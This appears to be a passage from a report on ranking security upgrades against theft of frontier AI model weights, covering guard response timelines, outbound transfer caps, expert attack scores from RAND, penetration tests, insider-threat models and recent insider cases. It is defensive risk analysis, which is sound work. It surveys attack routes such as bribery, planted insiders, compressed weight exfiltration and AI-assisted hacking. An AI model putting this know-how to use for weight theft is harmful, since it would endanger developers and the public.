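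A slow guard response can greatly reduce the chance of interrupting an intruder, even when the calculation allows for variation. In *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators*, Bennett and Sasser (1978) describe a saboteur who passes a camera and then two alarmed doors. Each door sensor detects 97% of intruders, but the saboteur needs only 3.6 minutes after getting through the first door, and the guards take four minutes to arrive. The door sensors alone would give an 11% chance of interruption. The camera, which detects 30% of intruders, raises that to 35%. A camera that detects 80% would raise it to 75%, while keeping the original camera and halving the response time would raise it to 91%.

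Halving the response time isn't always so valuable. In the same report's second example, a thief has to get out with what he has taken, and still needs more than nine minutes after passing the first door. Cutting the response time from four minutes to two raises the chance of interrupting him only from 91% to 98%.

### Interrupting a thief and stopping him

EASI estimates whether guards will arrive in time, but not what happens next. Sasser explains that its usefulness depends on assuming that the guards who arrive can stop the intruder or delay him until others come. If a data centre's guards can only watch and call the police, the relevant response time is that of the police.

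Sandia's course accounts for the confrontation by multiplying the probability of interruption by the probability of neutralisation, which is the chance that guards who interrupt an intruder gain control of him. Its slides describe this shortcut as "now-discredited", and the course uses it only because students have too little time for anything better. In practice, analysts simulate a detailed attack scenario or run exercises with people playing the attackers. The product of the two probabilities is probably good enough for a first ranking, as long as nobody mistakes it for a measured result.

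The detection figures also assume that the alarms work, but Gordon and Wyss (2005) observe in *Comparison of Two Methods to Quantify Cyber and Physical Security Effectiveness* that physical security increasingly relies on computers to operate.

### Outbound limits turn size into time

On a network, the size of the weights may cause the longest delay. A two-terabyte file takes about 27 minutes to send at 10 gigabits per second and 18.5 days at 10 megabits per second. Limiting outbound traffic to the slower speed gives the developer more than two weeks to find the thief.

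The idea of a critical detection point also applies here. If the limit is 100 megabits per second, the transfer takes 44 hours. A security team that needs a day to investigate an alarm and cut the connection would then need the alarm within the first 20 hours. At 10 gigabits per second, even a team that could cut the connection in half an hour would need an alarm before the copying began. Automatic cut-offs could respond much faster than people, but false alarms would interrupt legitimate work.

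A slower transfer is worth little if nobody notices it. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, use a simple model in which the defender has a fixed chance *p* of detecting the thief each day. If the transfer takes *T* days, the thief succeeds with probability

(1 − p)^T

A thief who faces a 10% chance of detection each day would complete an 18.5-day transfer 14% of the time, or 83% of the time if the daily chance were 1%. A 27-minute transfer would almost always succeed at either rate.

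The 1% figure may be too high for the more advanced groups, whose intrusions mostly go undiscovered for years, according to RAND's experts. If half of such intrusions went unnoticed for a full year, the daily chance of detection would be about 0.2%, and the thief would complete the 18.5-day transfer about 97% of the time. The real chance of detection is presumably higher, because moving terabytes of data is more conspicuous than staying idle on a network. But a slow transfer is probably harder to spot on any given day than a fast one, so a tighter limit on transfer speed may help less than the fixed daily chance implies.

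A tight enough limit on outbound data might work without detection. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) propose enforcing the limit in hardware. They argue that such a cap prevents theft over the network "even if attempts go undetected". At 100 kilobits per second, a two-terabyte file would take about five years to send, and by then the model would probably be long outdated.

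The argument for the cap depends on the weights being much larger than anything that legitimately has to leave, as the draft acknowledges. A developer can reduce legitimate outbound data by, for example, removing the model's intermediate reasoning or combining results before outputs cross the boundary. The cap would still be a considerable burden, because the draft requires any larger transfer between protected sites to travel on encrypted physical media, which could make it impractical to train one model across several locations. Thiergart and colleagues also keep monitoring and incident response alongside the cap.

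Brown and colleagues estimate that compression methods published in 2026 could cut the time needed to transfer stolen weights from months to days. A developer that calculates its transfer limit from the full file size may therefore have much less time to respond than it expects.

### What a single breach probability hides

The invented developer's breach probability of 0.5 for its outbound limit could come from an 18.5-day transfer with a 3.7% chance of detection each day, or from a 44-hour transfer with a 31% chance each day. In the first case, the developer could halve the breach probability by halving the permitted speed or roughly doubling the daily chance of detection. It couldn't tell from the 0.5 alone that these are alternatives, or which would be cheaper.

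Multiplying the barriers' scores also hides their order, because the product is the same in any order. On a timeline, a minute of delay can be decisive at the rack but is wasted at an unalarmed fence. The value of a sensor on a door depends on how long the barriers behind it hold.

Response time is even harder to fit in because it doesn't belong to any one barrier. Slower guards make every alarm on the route less valuable. In the fixed-time example, an extra 50 seconds of response time raises the intruder's chance of finishing uninterrupted from 10% to 50%. If the invented developer's 1% for its on-site route assumed the faster guards, the 50-second delay would raise it to 5%, above the 4% for the network route.

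The table shows how several upgrades to the data hall would change the chance of interruption. The last column uses the full EASI method with standard deviations of 30%.

| Upgrade | 300 s response, fixed times | 350 s response, fixed times | 350 s response, varying times |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Another 120 s of delay at the fence | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Fence sensor that detects half of intruders | 95% | 75% | 58% |
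| Outer door detection raised from 0.5 to 0.75 | 95% | 75% | 57% |
| Hall door detection raised from 0.8 to 0.9 | 95% | 50% | 52% |
| Another 30 s of delay at the rack | 90% | 90% | 59% |
| Guards respond 50 s faster | 90% | 90% | 66% |

If guards take 300 seconds to respond and times are fixed, only better detection helps. If they take 350 seconds, faster guards and extra delay at the rack rank highest, and a better sensor on the hall door, which tied for first at 300 seconds, adds nothing. Letting the times vary narrows the gaps between upgrades and gives the hall door sensor a little value. Faster guards still rank first, but extra delay at the rack is now worth about as much as a fence sensor, so a developer would be unwise to choose between those two using the fixed-time figures.

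Small improvements in timing can also be worth more together than separately. Suppose the guards' response time falls from 350 seconds to 340, and the rack delays a thief by another 15 seconds. If times are fixed, neither change helps alone, because the guards would still arrive too late after an alarm at the hall door. Together they raise the chance of interruption from 50% to 90%, because the guards would have 345 seconds after that alarm and need 340. A developer that always bought the best single upgrade would see no benefit in either change and might never try the pair.

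Before ranking upgrades on a guarded route, the developer should calculate the whole timeline with and without each one. It should then enter the overall chance that an attack along the route succeeds in the formula for total risk, instead of multiplying separate figures for the fence, door and rack. It also needs a realistic response time, which it can measure with unannounced drills before spending anything on stronger doors.

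## Where the breach probabilities come from

A developer can use a drill to time its guards, but not to measure how often a foreign intelligence service would get past the separation around its weights. For most barriers, it has to estimate the probability of a breach by combining expert opinion, security tests and records of attacks on other companies. None of these measures that probability directly, and each is subject to different errors.

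### RAND's expert scores

RAND's 2024 study appears to have the most detailed public numbers on the theft of weights. It lists 38 attack vectors, RAND's term for individual techniques that bring a thief closer to the weights, and scores each from 1 to 5 for each of RAND's five classes of attacker. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20%, 2 means 20–40%, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80%. The table below converts some of the scores into these bands.

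| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (deceiving staff) | 40–60% | 60–80% | over 80% | over 80% | over 80% |
| Finding and using an unknown software flaw | up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | over 80% | over 80% |
| Digital access to a network with no outside connection | up to 20% | up to 20% | 20–40% | 20–40% | 60–80% |
| Direct physical access to sensitive systems | up to 20% | up to 20% | 40–60% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
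| Evading physical access controls | up to 20% | up to 20% | up to 20% | 40–60% | over 80% |
| Penetrating physical hardware security | up to 20% | up to 20% | up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% |
| Armed break-in | up to 20% | up to 20% | up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% |
| Bribes and cooperation | up to 20% | up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | over 80% |
| Getting an agent hired | up to 20% | up to 20% | up to 20% | 40–60% | over 80% |

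Amateurs can deceive staff, and bribery becomes likely to work at OC3, the class of criminal groups and insiders. Most of the physical attacks score in the lowest band unless a state backs them. In the full table, nine vectors score 1 for every class up to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, though RAND's text counts eight. Four of the nine are physical. These scores therefore give a developer that mainly fears criminals little reason to spend heavily on protection against armed break-ins.

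RAND interviewed 32 experts: six information security specialists from government and six from the security industry, eight security staff and six other senior staff at frontier AI companies, four independent AI experts, and two specialists in insider threats. It asked them for estimates, showed them its tentative scores for comment, and then held workshops where they could argue in person. Most commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. So if nobody challenged a score, the experts may all have accepted it, or few of them may have looked at it.

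RAND describes the published scores as a conceptual "center of mass" of expert opinion, rounded to a whole number. They are not true averages, because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers. RAND also excluded opinions that the evidence contradicted, such as a claim that a class of attacker could not do something it had already done several times. Excluding them seems right, but it probably pushes the scores upwards, because records of past attacks can disprove only those opinions that underestimate attackers.

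The rounding also hides how far the experts disagreed. Their views varied fairly little on ordinary hacking but a great deal on physical access, suppliers and human intelligence (bribery, extortion and planted employees), and they varied more for OC4 and OC5 than for weaker attackers. The table therefore doesn't show that a door's score is much less certain than a firewall's, which is a problem for anyone comparing the two.

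### Why a score is not a breach probability

The scores can't be copied straight into the formula for total risk, because RAND's experts estimated whether an attacker could carry out a technique, while the formula needs the chance that a particular barrier fails once the attacker has reached it.

RAND asked its experts to imagine an average technology company with only SL1 protection, the kind that comes with ordinary commercial products. For techniques meant to overcome a specific defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, it told them to assume the company had that defence. The hardware score is therefore for an attack on protected hardware, while the social engineering score is for an attack on a fairly ordinary company. A developer near SL3 should resist social engineering better than that score implies, but the score can't be used to work out how much better.

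The experts' scores also had to include the attacker's willingness to go ahead, so multiplying the scores for several steps counts that willingness more than once and understates the chance of success. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an attacker is willing to try, and a willing attacker has an 80% chance of completing each of three steps. Each step would then score 40%, and multiplying the three scores gives 6.4%. But the attacker only has to decide once, so the real chance of completing all three steps is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 25.6%, four times as high.

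RAND's scores also reflect the attacker's ability to perform any other attacks that a technique depends on. A breach probability leaves those out, because the formula already counts the earlier barriers separately. Multiplying RAND's scores along a route would therefore count some of the difficulty twice and make long routes look safer than they are.

A barrier may also be vulnerable to more than one technique. If three independent techniques each have a 30% chance of success, an attacker who tries all three will get past the barrier 66% of the time, a figure that no single row of the table shows.

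RAND also describes the attacker in two slightly different ways. The note under the table refers to an arbitrary actor in each class, while the accompanying explanation says the scores represent whichever actor in the class is best at the attack. The difference matters most at OC3, where one column covers both an employee with a grudge and a gang of ten professional hackers. Under the second reading, the column could describe the gang in one row and the employee in the next, giving a combination of abilities that no real attacker would have.

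The bands are also wide. Four barriers that each score 3 could give a route anything from a 2.6% to a 13% chance of success. The lowest band is worse because it covers both a 19% chance and a one-in-a-million chance, so a developer can't use it to choose between two strong barriers. An upgrade that cut a breach probability from 78% to 62% wouldn't change the score, but it might still be well worth buying on a route that attackers often try.

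RAND used the scores to assign security measures to security levels. If a vector scored above 1 for a class of attacker, RAND placed the measures against it in the matching level, or in a lower level if weaker attackers could manage it too. The scores suit that purpose well, and they can also help a developer decide which routes to draw for which attackers. To get probabilities, the developer would do better to ask experts its own conditional questions, such as "Given an OC4 group that already controls a staff laptop, what is the chance that it crosses into the weight environment within a year?"

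The follow-up study on research secrets came a little closer to what a ranking needs, because it compared attacks with defences. For their workshop in May 2025, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked twenty experts to rate how feasible each attack was and how well defences could mitigate it. They then calculated "gap scores" by comparing the attacker's capability with the strength of the mitigation, and used these to find security levels that were too weak or too strong.

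However, the experts gave yes-or-no ratings, which the researchers combined and converted to a five-point scale. The score measures agreement more than likelihood. If all twenty experts answered yes because they thought an attack had a 60% chance of succeeding, the score would be the same as if they had thought success certain. The study also deliberately doesn't rank the measures within a level.

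### Tests and past attacks

Penetration tests and red teams, in which hired specialists try to break in, come closest to measuring a breach probability. The developer can give the testers a staff account or let them into the lobby, then see whether they get past the next barrier. RAND's measures for SL3 include continual penetration testing, physical security tests, and an elite outside team that has access to the system's design and code and also tests insider threats.

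Breach probabilities estimated from tests are uncertain because there are few tests. If testers fail in all ten attempts, the breach probability could still be as high as 26% (at the usual 95% confidence level). If they succeed in three out of ten, it could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. A developer would need 59 failed attempts in a row to show with the same confidence that the breach probability is below 5%. Those attempts would also have to be independent, and repeated attempts by the same team on the same door hardly are.

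If testers break in, the developer will normally fix the weakness they used, so the test result probably overstates the remaining risk. Tests may also understate the risk from states, which can spend years on an attack and break the law, while testers work for weeks within legal limits. Tests are perhaps most useful when the same team runs them under the same rules before and after an upgrade, because comparing the results gives some idea of how much difference the upgrade made.

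Records of past attacks have a different gap, because many failed attempts go unreported. Suppose bribed employees stole secrets from thirty companies last year. To calculate a breach probability, we would also need to know how many employees refused a bribe, and neither the employee nor the briber has much reason to report a refusal. Records are better at showing that an attack route exists. RAND used them this way, listing most of its attack vectors because it could find a real attack that had used them.

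For capable states, even the number of successes is unreliable, because most of their operations stay secret. RAND also objects to judging an attack by its price. A flaw in a web browser might cost $500,000 to find or buy, but a state that already has a stock of such flaws can use one again for much less. An analyst who considered only the $500,000 could underestimate how many attackers would use such a flaw on one target.

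A breach probability also needs a stated time period and number of attempts. RAND's scores refer to a single operation, and RAND estimates that the top states can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year. If each attempt on a developer had a 2% chance of success and there were 20 independent attempts in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be 33%. Two experts may therefore give very different probabilities because they are assuming different numbers of attempts.

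### Quantitative risk models

Companies that want to express cyber risk in money often use Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR). The analyst estimates how many attacks will happen in a year, what share will succeed and how much each success will cost. The analyst can estimate the share that succeeds by comparing the attacker's capability with the strength of the defence. The analyst enters each quantity as a range, and a computer simulation combines the ranges into a spread of possible annual losses.

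FAIR is a good discipline, but it produces no new evidence about barriers. It also requires a figure for the loss from a theft, which might be the hardest number to estimate for frontier weights. Ranking upgrades by gain can mostly avoid the need for that figure, because if the loss is about the same whichever route the thief takes, it multiplies every upgrade's benefit by the same amount and doesn't change their order.

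In 2025, researchers led by the organisation SaferAI applied a similar approach to AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) sets out the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) uses it to estimate how much AI adds to the damage from cyberattacks. The second paper covers nine scenarios, from amateurs sending deceptive emails to espionage by a leading state. For each scenario, the researchers calculated the damage by multiplying the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success.

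They considered attack trees but rejected them because no single network could represent a whole class of victims, data on specific network layouts is sparse, and experts might have to supply an impossible number of estimates. The first objection doesn't apply to a developer, which only has to model its own network. The other two are a good reason to keep the map small, since an expert can think properly about eight barriers but probably not eighty.

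For one scenario, nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates, discussed their differences and then estimated again. In this method, each expert gives a most likely value and a range around it. Each expert's figures are simulated separately and the results are then pooled, which preserves the disagreement between experts. RAND's single scores lose this information. If one expert puts a barrier's breach probability at 10% and another puts it at 90%, an average of 50% represents neither view, and a developer would learn more by running the ranking once with each estimate.

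Nine experts couldn't cover nine scenarios in the same depth, so the researchers also had language models simulate experts. When Murray and colleagues compared the two groups, the models' probability estimates closely followed the humans'. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the size of the damage, agreed less well and were often lower. The total risk calculated from the models' estimates was therefore lower, and the difference grew as the AI capabilities became more advanced.

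These results suggest that a developer that can't find enough experts could use language models to draft its breach probabilities, though it would be safer to have experts then widen the ranges and correct the estimates. Murray and colleagues similarly had one expert review all the language models' estimates for implausible values. The comparison tested agreement with people who might themselves be wrong, and it covered attacks on ordinary companies, which are much better documented than attacks on AI developers. The language models also gave narrower ranges than the humans did, so a developer that used those ranges unchanged would get a ranking that looked more stable than it is.

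They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They published them so that experts can find precisely where they disagree, which is hard when everyone writes "significant risk". This might also be the best argument for a developer's first set of breach probabilities, even if everyone involved expects to replace most of them.

### Ranges instead of single values

A developer unsure whether a breach probability is 0.25 can enter a range instead, perhaps 0.1 to 0.5. A computer then draws a value for each barrier from its range, calculates the gain from each upgrade and records which upgrade gains the most. Repeating this several thousand times shows how often each upgrade ranks first. FAIR uses this technique, called Monte Carlo simulation, as do Murray and colleagues.

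The risks for the invented developer from earlier can be worked out with a formula. The chance of success is 1% for the on-site route, 4% for the network route and 1% for the insider route. The network and insider routes share the weight interface and the outbound limit, so suppose for simplicity that their risks rise and fall together. The two uncertain quantities are then the on-site risk of 1% and the combined network and insider risk of about 5%. Assume that the errors in these two estimates are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, so that a true value of twice the estimate is as likely as one of half. Each upgrade still halves one breach probability.

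| True risk lies, with 90% confidence, within | Outbound limit beats fence | Foothold beats fence | Outbound limit beats foothold |
|---|---|---|---|
| a factor of 2 of the estimate | over 99% | 99% | always |
| a factor of 3 | 96% | 93% | always |
| a factor of 10 | 79% | 76% | always |

With an error of up to a factor of ten, the on-site risk could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. Even so, the outbound limit ranks first about four times in five. The fence, or another barrier on the same route, ranks first the rest of the time.

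The order in the last column doesn't depend on the estimated breach probabilities, because the outbound limit protects the insider route as well as the network route. A developer that trusts its map can therefore be confident about some comparisons before it has estimated anything.

The developer can't be as confident about what an upgrade will do as it is about the existing barriers. If the new outbound limit cut the breach probability at its barrier by less than about 40%, and the foothold upgrade still halved the probability at its own, the foothold upgrade would rank higher. For closely matched upgrades, the developer would probably learn more from testing the products than from another round of questions about the existing barriers.

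Errors that run in the same direction distort the total more than the ranking. If the experts were too pessimistic and all eight probabilities should be a fifth lower, the total chance of theft would be 2.6% rather than 5.9%. The upgrades would stay in the same order, and the network route would still be about three times as risky as the on-site route, down from four times. The ratio falls because the network route has four factors and the on-site route has three, so a shared error compounds more on the network route.

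Even a good ranking can be unreliable where two upgrades have similar gains. On the original estimates, halving the chance of a willing insider and halving the fence's breach probability each gain about half a point, so a small error in either estimate could reverse their order. It makes more sense to treat them as tied and choose by cost or speed than to spend months refining the estimates.

The upgrade that comes first in the most simulations may not be the best purchase. If upgrade A beats upgrade B by 0.1 points in 60% of the simulations and loses to it by 2 points in the other 40%, A comes first more often, but B gains 0.74 points more on average. The developer should also look at the average gain, and perhaps at the worst cases if it cares more about avoiding a very high risk than about the average.

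All of this covers only the uncertainty that analysts included in the model. A simulation won't reveal an attack route they left out. It is a separate question whether a single probability can even describe an attacker who reacts to the defences.

### Estimates go out of date

RAND published an interim version of its study in 2023 and the final version in May 2024, and it defined the scores as estimates of feasibility at the time. It marked seven of the 38 vectors as attacks whose nature could change very rapidly: social engineering, password cracking and the five attacks specific to AI systems. Perhaps the most conspicuous omission from that list now is the discovery of unknown software flaws.

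AI systems have become much better at hacking since then. Murray and colleagues give results for Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5% of them in May 2024. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, solved about 20%, and Claude 4.5, from later that year, solved 60%. These figures can't be used as breach probabilities, because the exercises are simpler than a defended company network. Hacktron AI's researchers came considerably closer to the real problem when they used Claude in the test that got them into OpenAI's private code.

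Murray and colleagues estimated that the AI systems available in 2025 raised the total risk in seven of their nine scenarios. In their estimates, AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or strong attackers more than weak ones. It helped most at three stages of an attack, including gaining initial access.

Even if AI made a foothold certain, the invented developer's probability of a breach through the network route would rise only from 4% to 5%, because its foothold barrier already fails 80% of the time. If AI instead doubled the chance of crossing the separation, from 0.25 to 0.5, the network route would double to 8% and the total breach probability would reach 9.8%. An outdated estimate causes the most error where the estimated chance of failure was low, because that chance has more room to rise.

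The order of upgrades would shift as well. AI can help an intruder write code or search for flaws, but it helps him much less in getting over a fence. With the separation at 0.5, halving the outbound limit's breach probability would gain 4.4 points, up from 2.4, while halving the fence's would still gain about half a point. The outbound limit's gain would go from about five times the fence's to nearly ten times. AI can also help defenders, for instance by finding flaws before an attacker does, so the shift needn't always go this way.

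Better tools might also move attackers into a higher column of RAND's table. In a press release illustrating its scores, RAND (2024) put an amateur's chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in the software that runs AI models below 20%, and the most capable state's above 80%. Nobody knows how much of that gap a good AI system now closes. For unknown software flaws in general, RAND's range rises from 20–40% for a lone professional (OC2) to 60–80% for a criminal group (OC3). If AI let lone professionals perform like criminal groups, each attempt would be more likely to succeed. The developer would also face more attempts, since there are presumably many more lone professionals than organised groups.

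A developer can limit the damage from outdated estimates by recording beside each one its date, the class of attacker and the AI systems that attackers could use at the time. When a much more capable system appears, the developer should first revisit the low estimates for software barriers on the riskiest routes. In the invented example, that means revisiting the estimates for the separation and the weight interface before the one for the fence.

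## What the model assumes about insiders

The hypothetical developer's 5% chance of a willing insider is probably the weakest of its eight estimates. No drill or penetration test can check it, and a one-point error in it changes the total more than a one-point error in any other estimate. It also depends on who counts as an insider and which barriers that person would still have to get past to reach the weights.

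### Careless, coerced, recruited and planted

A careless insider helps a thief unintentionally, for example by opening a malicious attachment or holding a door for a stranger. The invented developer's map already includes such mistakes in the 80% chance that an outsider gains a first foothold. Adding careless insiders to the willing ones would count those mistakes twice.

Other insiders know what they are doing. A coerced insider gives in to threats, for example against relatives abroad. A recruited insider joined honestly and later agreed to steal, perhaps for money. A planted insider took the job in order to steal. RAND's experts thought that bribery would usually work for a criminal group, but gave the same group at most a 20% chance of getting an agent hired. However, *When Trusted Access Becomes A Threat* (2026), a commentary by the law firm BakerHostetler, describes some criminal groups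 that place their own people in companies under false identities, and others that approach dissatisfied or recently laid-off staff on LinkedIn.

Many upgrades work mainly against one kind of insider. Suppose the developer's 5% consists of 3% for recruited insiders and 1% each for coerced and planted ones. Hiring checks that catch half of the planted insiders would lower the total only to 4.5%, for a gain of about 0.1 points. The half-point gain in the original ranking rests on the assumption that the upgrade halves all three.

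An insider working alone has to do everything, including getting a very large file past the outbound limit, while one helping an outsider might contribute only a password or an open door and leave the difficult parts to specialists. Such a helper doesn't need access to the weights, so a developer that worries only about its researchers could overlook the risk from a guard or a technician.

### Putting an insider on the map

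Models usually represent an insider by starting the attack route further in. The hypothetical insider here starts inside the environment that holds the weights, so he doesn't have to gain a foothold or cross the separation. An employee in the finance department would already have a foothold but would still have to cross the separation. If the willing insider worked in finance, the insider route would succeed with probability 0.05 × 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.25%. The separation would then protect against both hackers and insiders, and halving the probability of breaching either it or the outbound limit would reduce the probability of theft by 2.1 percentage points.

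Some insiders run the barriers themselves. If the willing insider maintains the weight interface, the developer should set that barrier's breach probability to 1 on his route and leave it at 0.4 for hackers. The probability for the insider route then rises to 2.5%. Improving the interface no longer helps against him, so it drops from joint first place to a tie with the foothold and the separation.

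Suppose collusion adds another route to the weights, with a 5% chance that a guard lets an outsider through both the fence and the hall door. The outsider then faces only the hardware that protects the stored weights, so this route succeeds with probability 0.05 × 0.25, or 1.25%. Upgrading any of the three on-site barriers was worth the same before this route was added, but better hardware is now worth twice as much as a better fence because it still works when a guard helps the outsider.

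| Gain from halving, in points | Original map | Insider runs the interface | Guard may help an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbound limit | 2.4 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| Weight interface | 2.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| First foothold | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Separation | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Chance of a willing insider | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Protected hardware | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Fence and guards | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
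| Hall door | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *Total probability of theft* | *5.9%* | *7.3%* | *7.1%* |

In the last column, the insider upgrade halves the chance of a corrupt guard as well.

All of these versions multiply the insider route's probability of success by the probability that a willing insider exists. A frontier developer can be almost certain of facing outside attackers, but it can't assume that someone on its staff will try to steal the weights this year. Assuming that a willing insider certainly exists raises the original total to 24% and makes halving the outbound limit's breach probability worth 11.3 points. That assumption is a reasonable stress test of the barriers, but a poor guide to spending if willing insiders are rare. Leaving insiders out lowers the total to 5.0%. The outbound limit then protects only the network route, so it loses its lead and ties with the foothold at 2.0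 points.

### A chance that grows with headcount

The developer can get a chance of a willing insider from the number of people who have access. If each of *n* people has a chance *r* of becoming willing during the year, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is

q = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If the chance is 0.1% per person, it is about 5% for 50 people, which is the invented developer's figure, and about 30% for 360 people. The chance per person hasn't changed, but the insider route now succeeds with probability 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 6%, which makes it the riskiest of the three routes.

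| Gain from halving, in points | 50 people (5%) | 360 people (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Outbound limit | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Weight interface | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Chance of a willing insider | 0.5 | 2.9 |
| First foothold | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Separation | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Fence and guards | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hall door | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Protected hardware | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *Total probability of theft* | *5.9%* | *10.7%* |

The upgrade that reduces the chance of a willing insider rises from joint last to third place, behind only the two barriers that both insiders and hackers have to pass. With these numbers, it overtakes reducing the chance of a network foothold at about 220 people, when the insider route becomes riskier than the network route. A developer that ranked its upgrades when it was small and has since hired quickly may therefore be using an outdated ranking.

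The developer can also change the number of people with access, which is a variable in the formula. Cutting it from 360 back to 50 would gain 4.8 points, the same as halving the outbound limit's breach probability. The cut might cost little, but it would annoy the 310 people who lost access and slow some of their work.

The right *n* depends on what the thief wants to steal. The Indian Express cited five people familiar with OpenAI's practices, who said the company kept most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared one does not contain model weights. If so, far more people may have access to the company's research secrets than to its weights, and a developer that used its whole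 staff as *n* would overstate the risk to the weights.

The 0.1% is also invented, and the ranking depends on it. With 360 people, a rate of 0.01% gives a 3.5% chance of a willing insider, which puts the insider upgrade back in last place. A rate of 1% gives 97%. There seems to be no good public figure for how often staff at AI companies become willing to steal, and a developer might reasonably defend any rate in that range. The developer can still use the formula for comparisons, because whatever the rate, halving the headcount roughly halves the chance of a willing insider as long as that chance is small.

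The formula has two weaknesses even if *r* is right. First, people may not decide independently, since a bitter round of layoffs or a foreign recruitment drive could affect many of them at once. Second, *q* is the chance of at least one willing insider, so the formula counts five willing insiders as one attempt. If each willing person tries separately, with a 20% chance of success, the chance of theft by the insider route becomes 1 − (1 − 0.2r)ⁿ. For 360 people that is 6.9% rather than 6.0%, a small difference. For 1,000 people it is 18.1% rather than 12.6%, so a large developer should use the second formula.

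### Ding, OpenAI and a defence contractor

Two recent cases at AI companies give some idea of what insiders do, although neither is a proven theft of weights.

Linwei Ding was a software engineer at Google. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than two thousand pages of confidential information to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages covered Google's AI chips and the systems that link thousands of them into a supercomputer. A jury convicted him in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

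In August the judge overturned part of the verdict, throwing out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit China's government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The trade-secret counts stood, and in September the judge sentenced him to a day less than twelve months in prison. He is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). At the trial his lawyer argued that Ding had never used the documents, passed them on or tried to sell them (Bloomberg Government, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*, 2026).

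The Ding case shows why it is hard to assign a separate probability to each kind of insider. The uploads began in about May 2022, and by around June Ding was discussing a senior job at a Chinese start-up. He later founded a Chinese company. He could have been recruited, or he could have acted alone and looked for a buyer afterwards. Vetting designed to find agents of a foreign state might have missed him in either case.

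The Ding case supports starting an insider's route well inside the developer's defences, because Ding used access that Google had given him. It is weaker evidence about the outbound limit. Two thousand pages hold far less data than a model's weights, so a cap that would delay a stolen model for weeks would have let the pages through at once. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* adds that while he was in China, an intern used his badge to make him appear to be at the office. An entry log shows only whose badge was used, so a developer that relies on one to spot unusual behaviour should allow for borrowed badges.

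The OpenAI case is still an allegation. Prosecutors charged an engineer in October 2026 with illegally intercepting conversations, after the company's security team found a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room. They say he had no authority to enter the room. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026), investigators recovered no files from the device's memory card, and OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken model weights.

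Prosecutors also say that a member of the Saudi royal family had been trying to recruit the engineer for an AI project (Metz and Mekelburg, *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*). His lawyer disputes the suggestion of foreign espionage and points out that the engineer is not charged with acting as a foreign agent. The judge refused bail in October but ordered the engineer's release on a $1 million bond in November. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said (AFP, *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case*, 2026).

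If the allegation is true, an employee used his access to the building to get into a room that was closed to him. The invented developer's map has no such route, because its only insider attacks through the network. An employee with a building pass is already inside the fence, so a fuller map would give him a second route through the hall door and the protected hardware, with probability 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.25%.

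Senior employees can be thieves too. The Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months for Selling Stolen Trade Secrets* describes how Peter Williams, a former general manager at an American defence contractor, sold components for hacking tools to a Russian broker. Companies tend to give their most senior people the most access and the least supervision, so using the same *r* for everyone may understate the risk those people pose.

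These cases don't help much in estimating *r* because they include only people who came under suspicion. Nobody knows how many others took something and left unnoticed.

### Two-person rules

A two-person rule requires a second authorised person to approve or witness a sensitive act. Thiergart and colleagues propose two versions in their draft standard for SL5. The first would require dual authorisation for critical operations on the most capable models. The second, two-person integrity, would forbid anyone from being alone in areas that hold protected information. The draft also sorts staff into five sensitivity levels, with deeper vetting and closer monitoring at each higher level, but leaves open whether a private company can vet people well enough without government help.

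In the model, the rule is one more barrier on the insider's route, and its breach probability is the chance that the second person lets a theft go ahead. If the second person at the developer with 360 people is a randomly chosen colleague who always checks properly, the theft succeeds only when that colleague is also willing, which has a probability of 0.1%. The insider route then adds almost nothing to the total, which falls from 10.7% to 5.0%. That 5.7-point reduction is larger than any in the table above.

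An insider may not have to accept a random colleague, though. Among 360 people, the chance that at least two are willing is about 5%. If those two could find each other and arrange to work together, the rule would do about as much good as cutting the number of people with access to 50, which is still a large gain of 4.7 points. This estimate assumes that insiders become willing independently, but a recruiter who has won over one employee may well ask him to suggest a friend.

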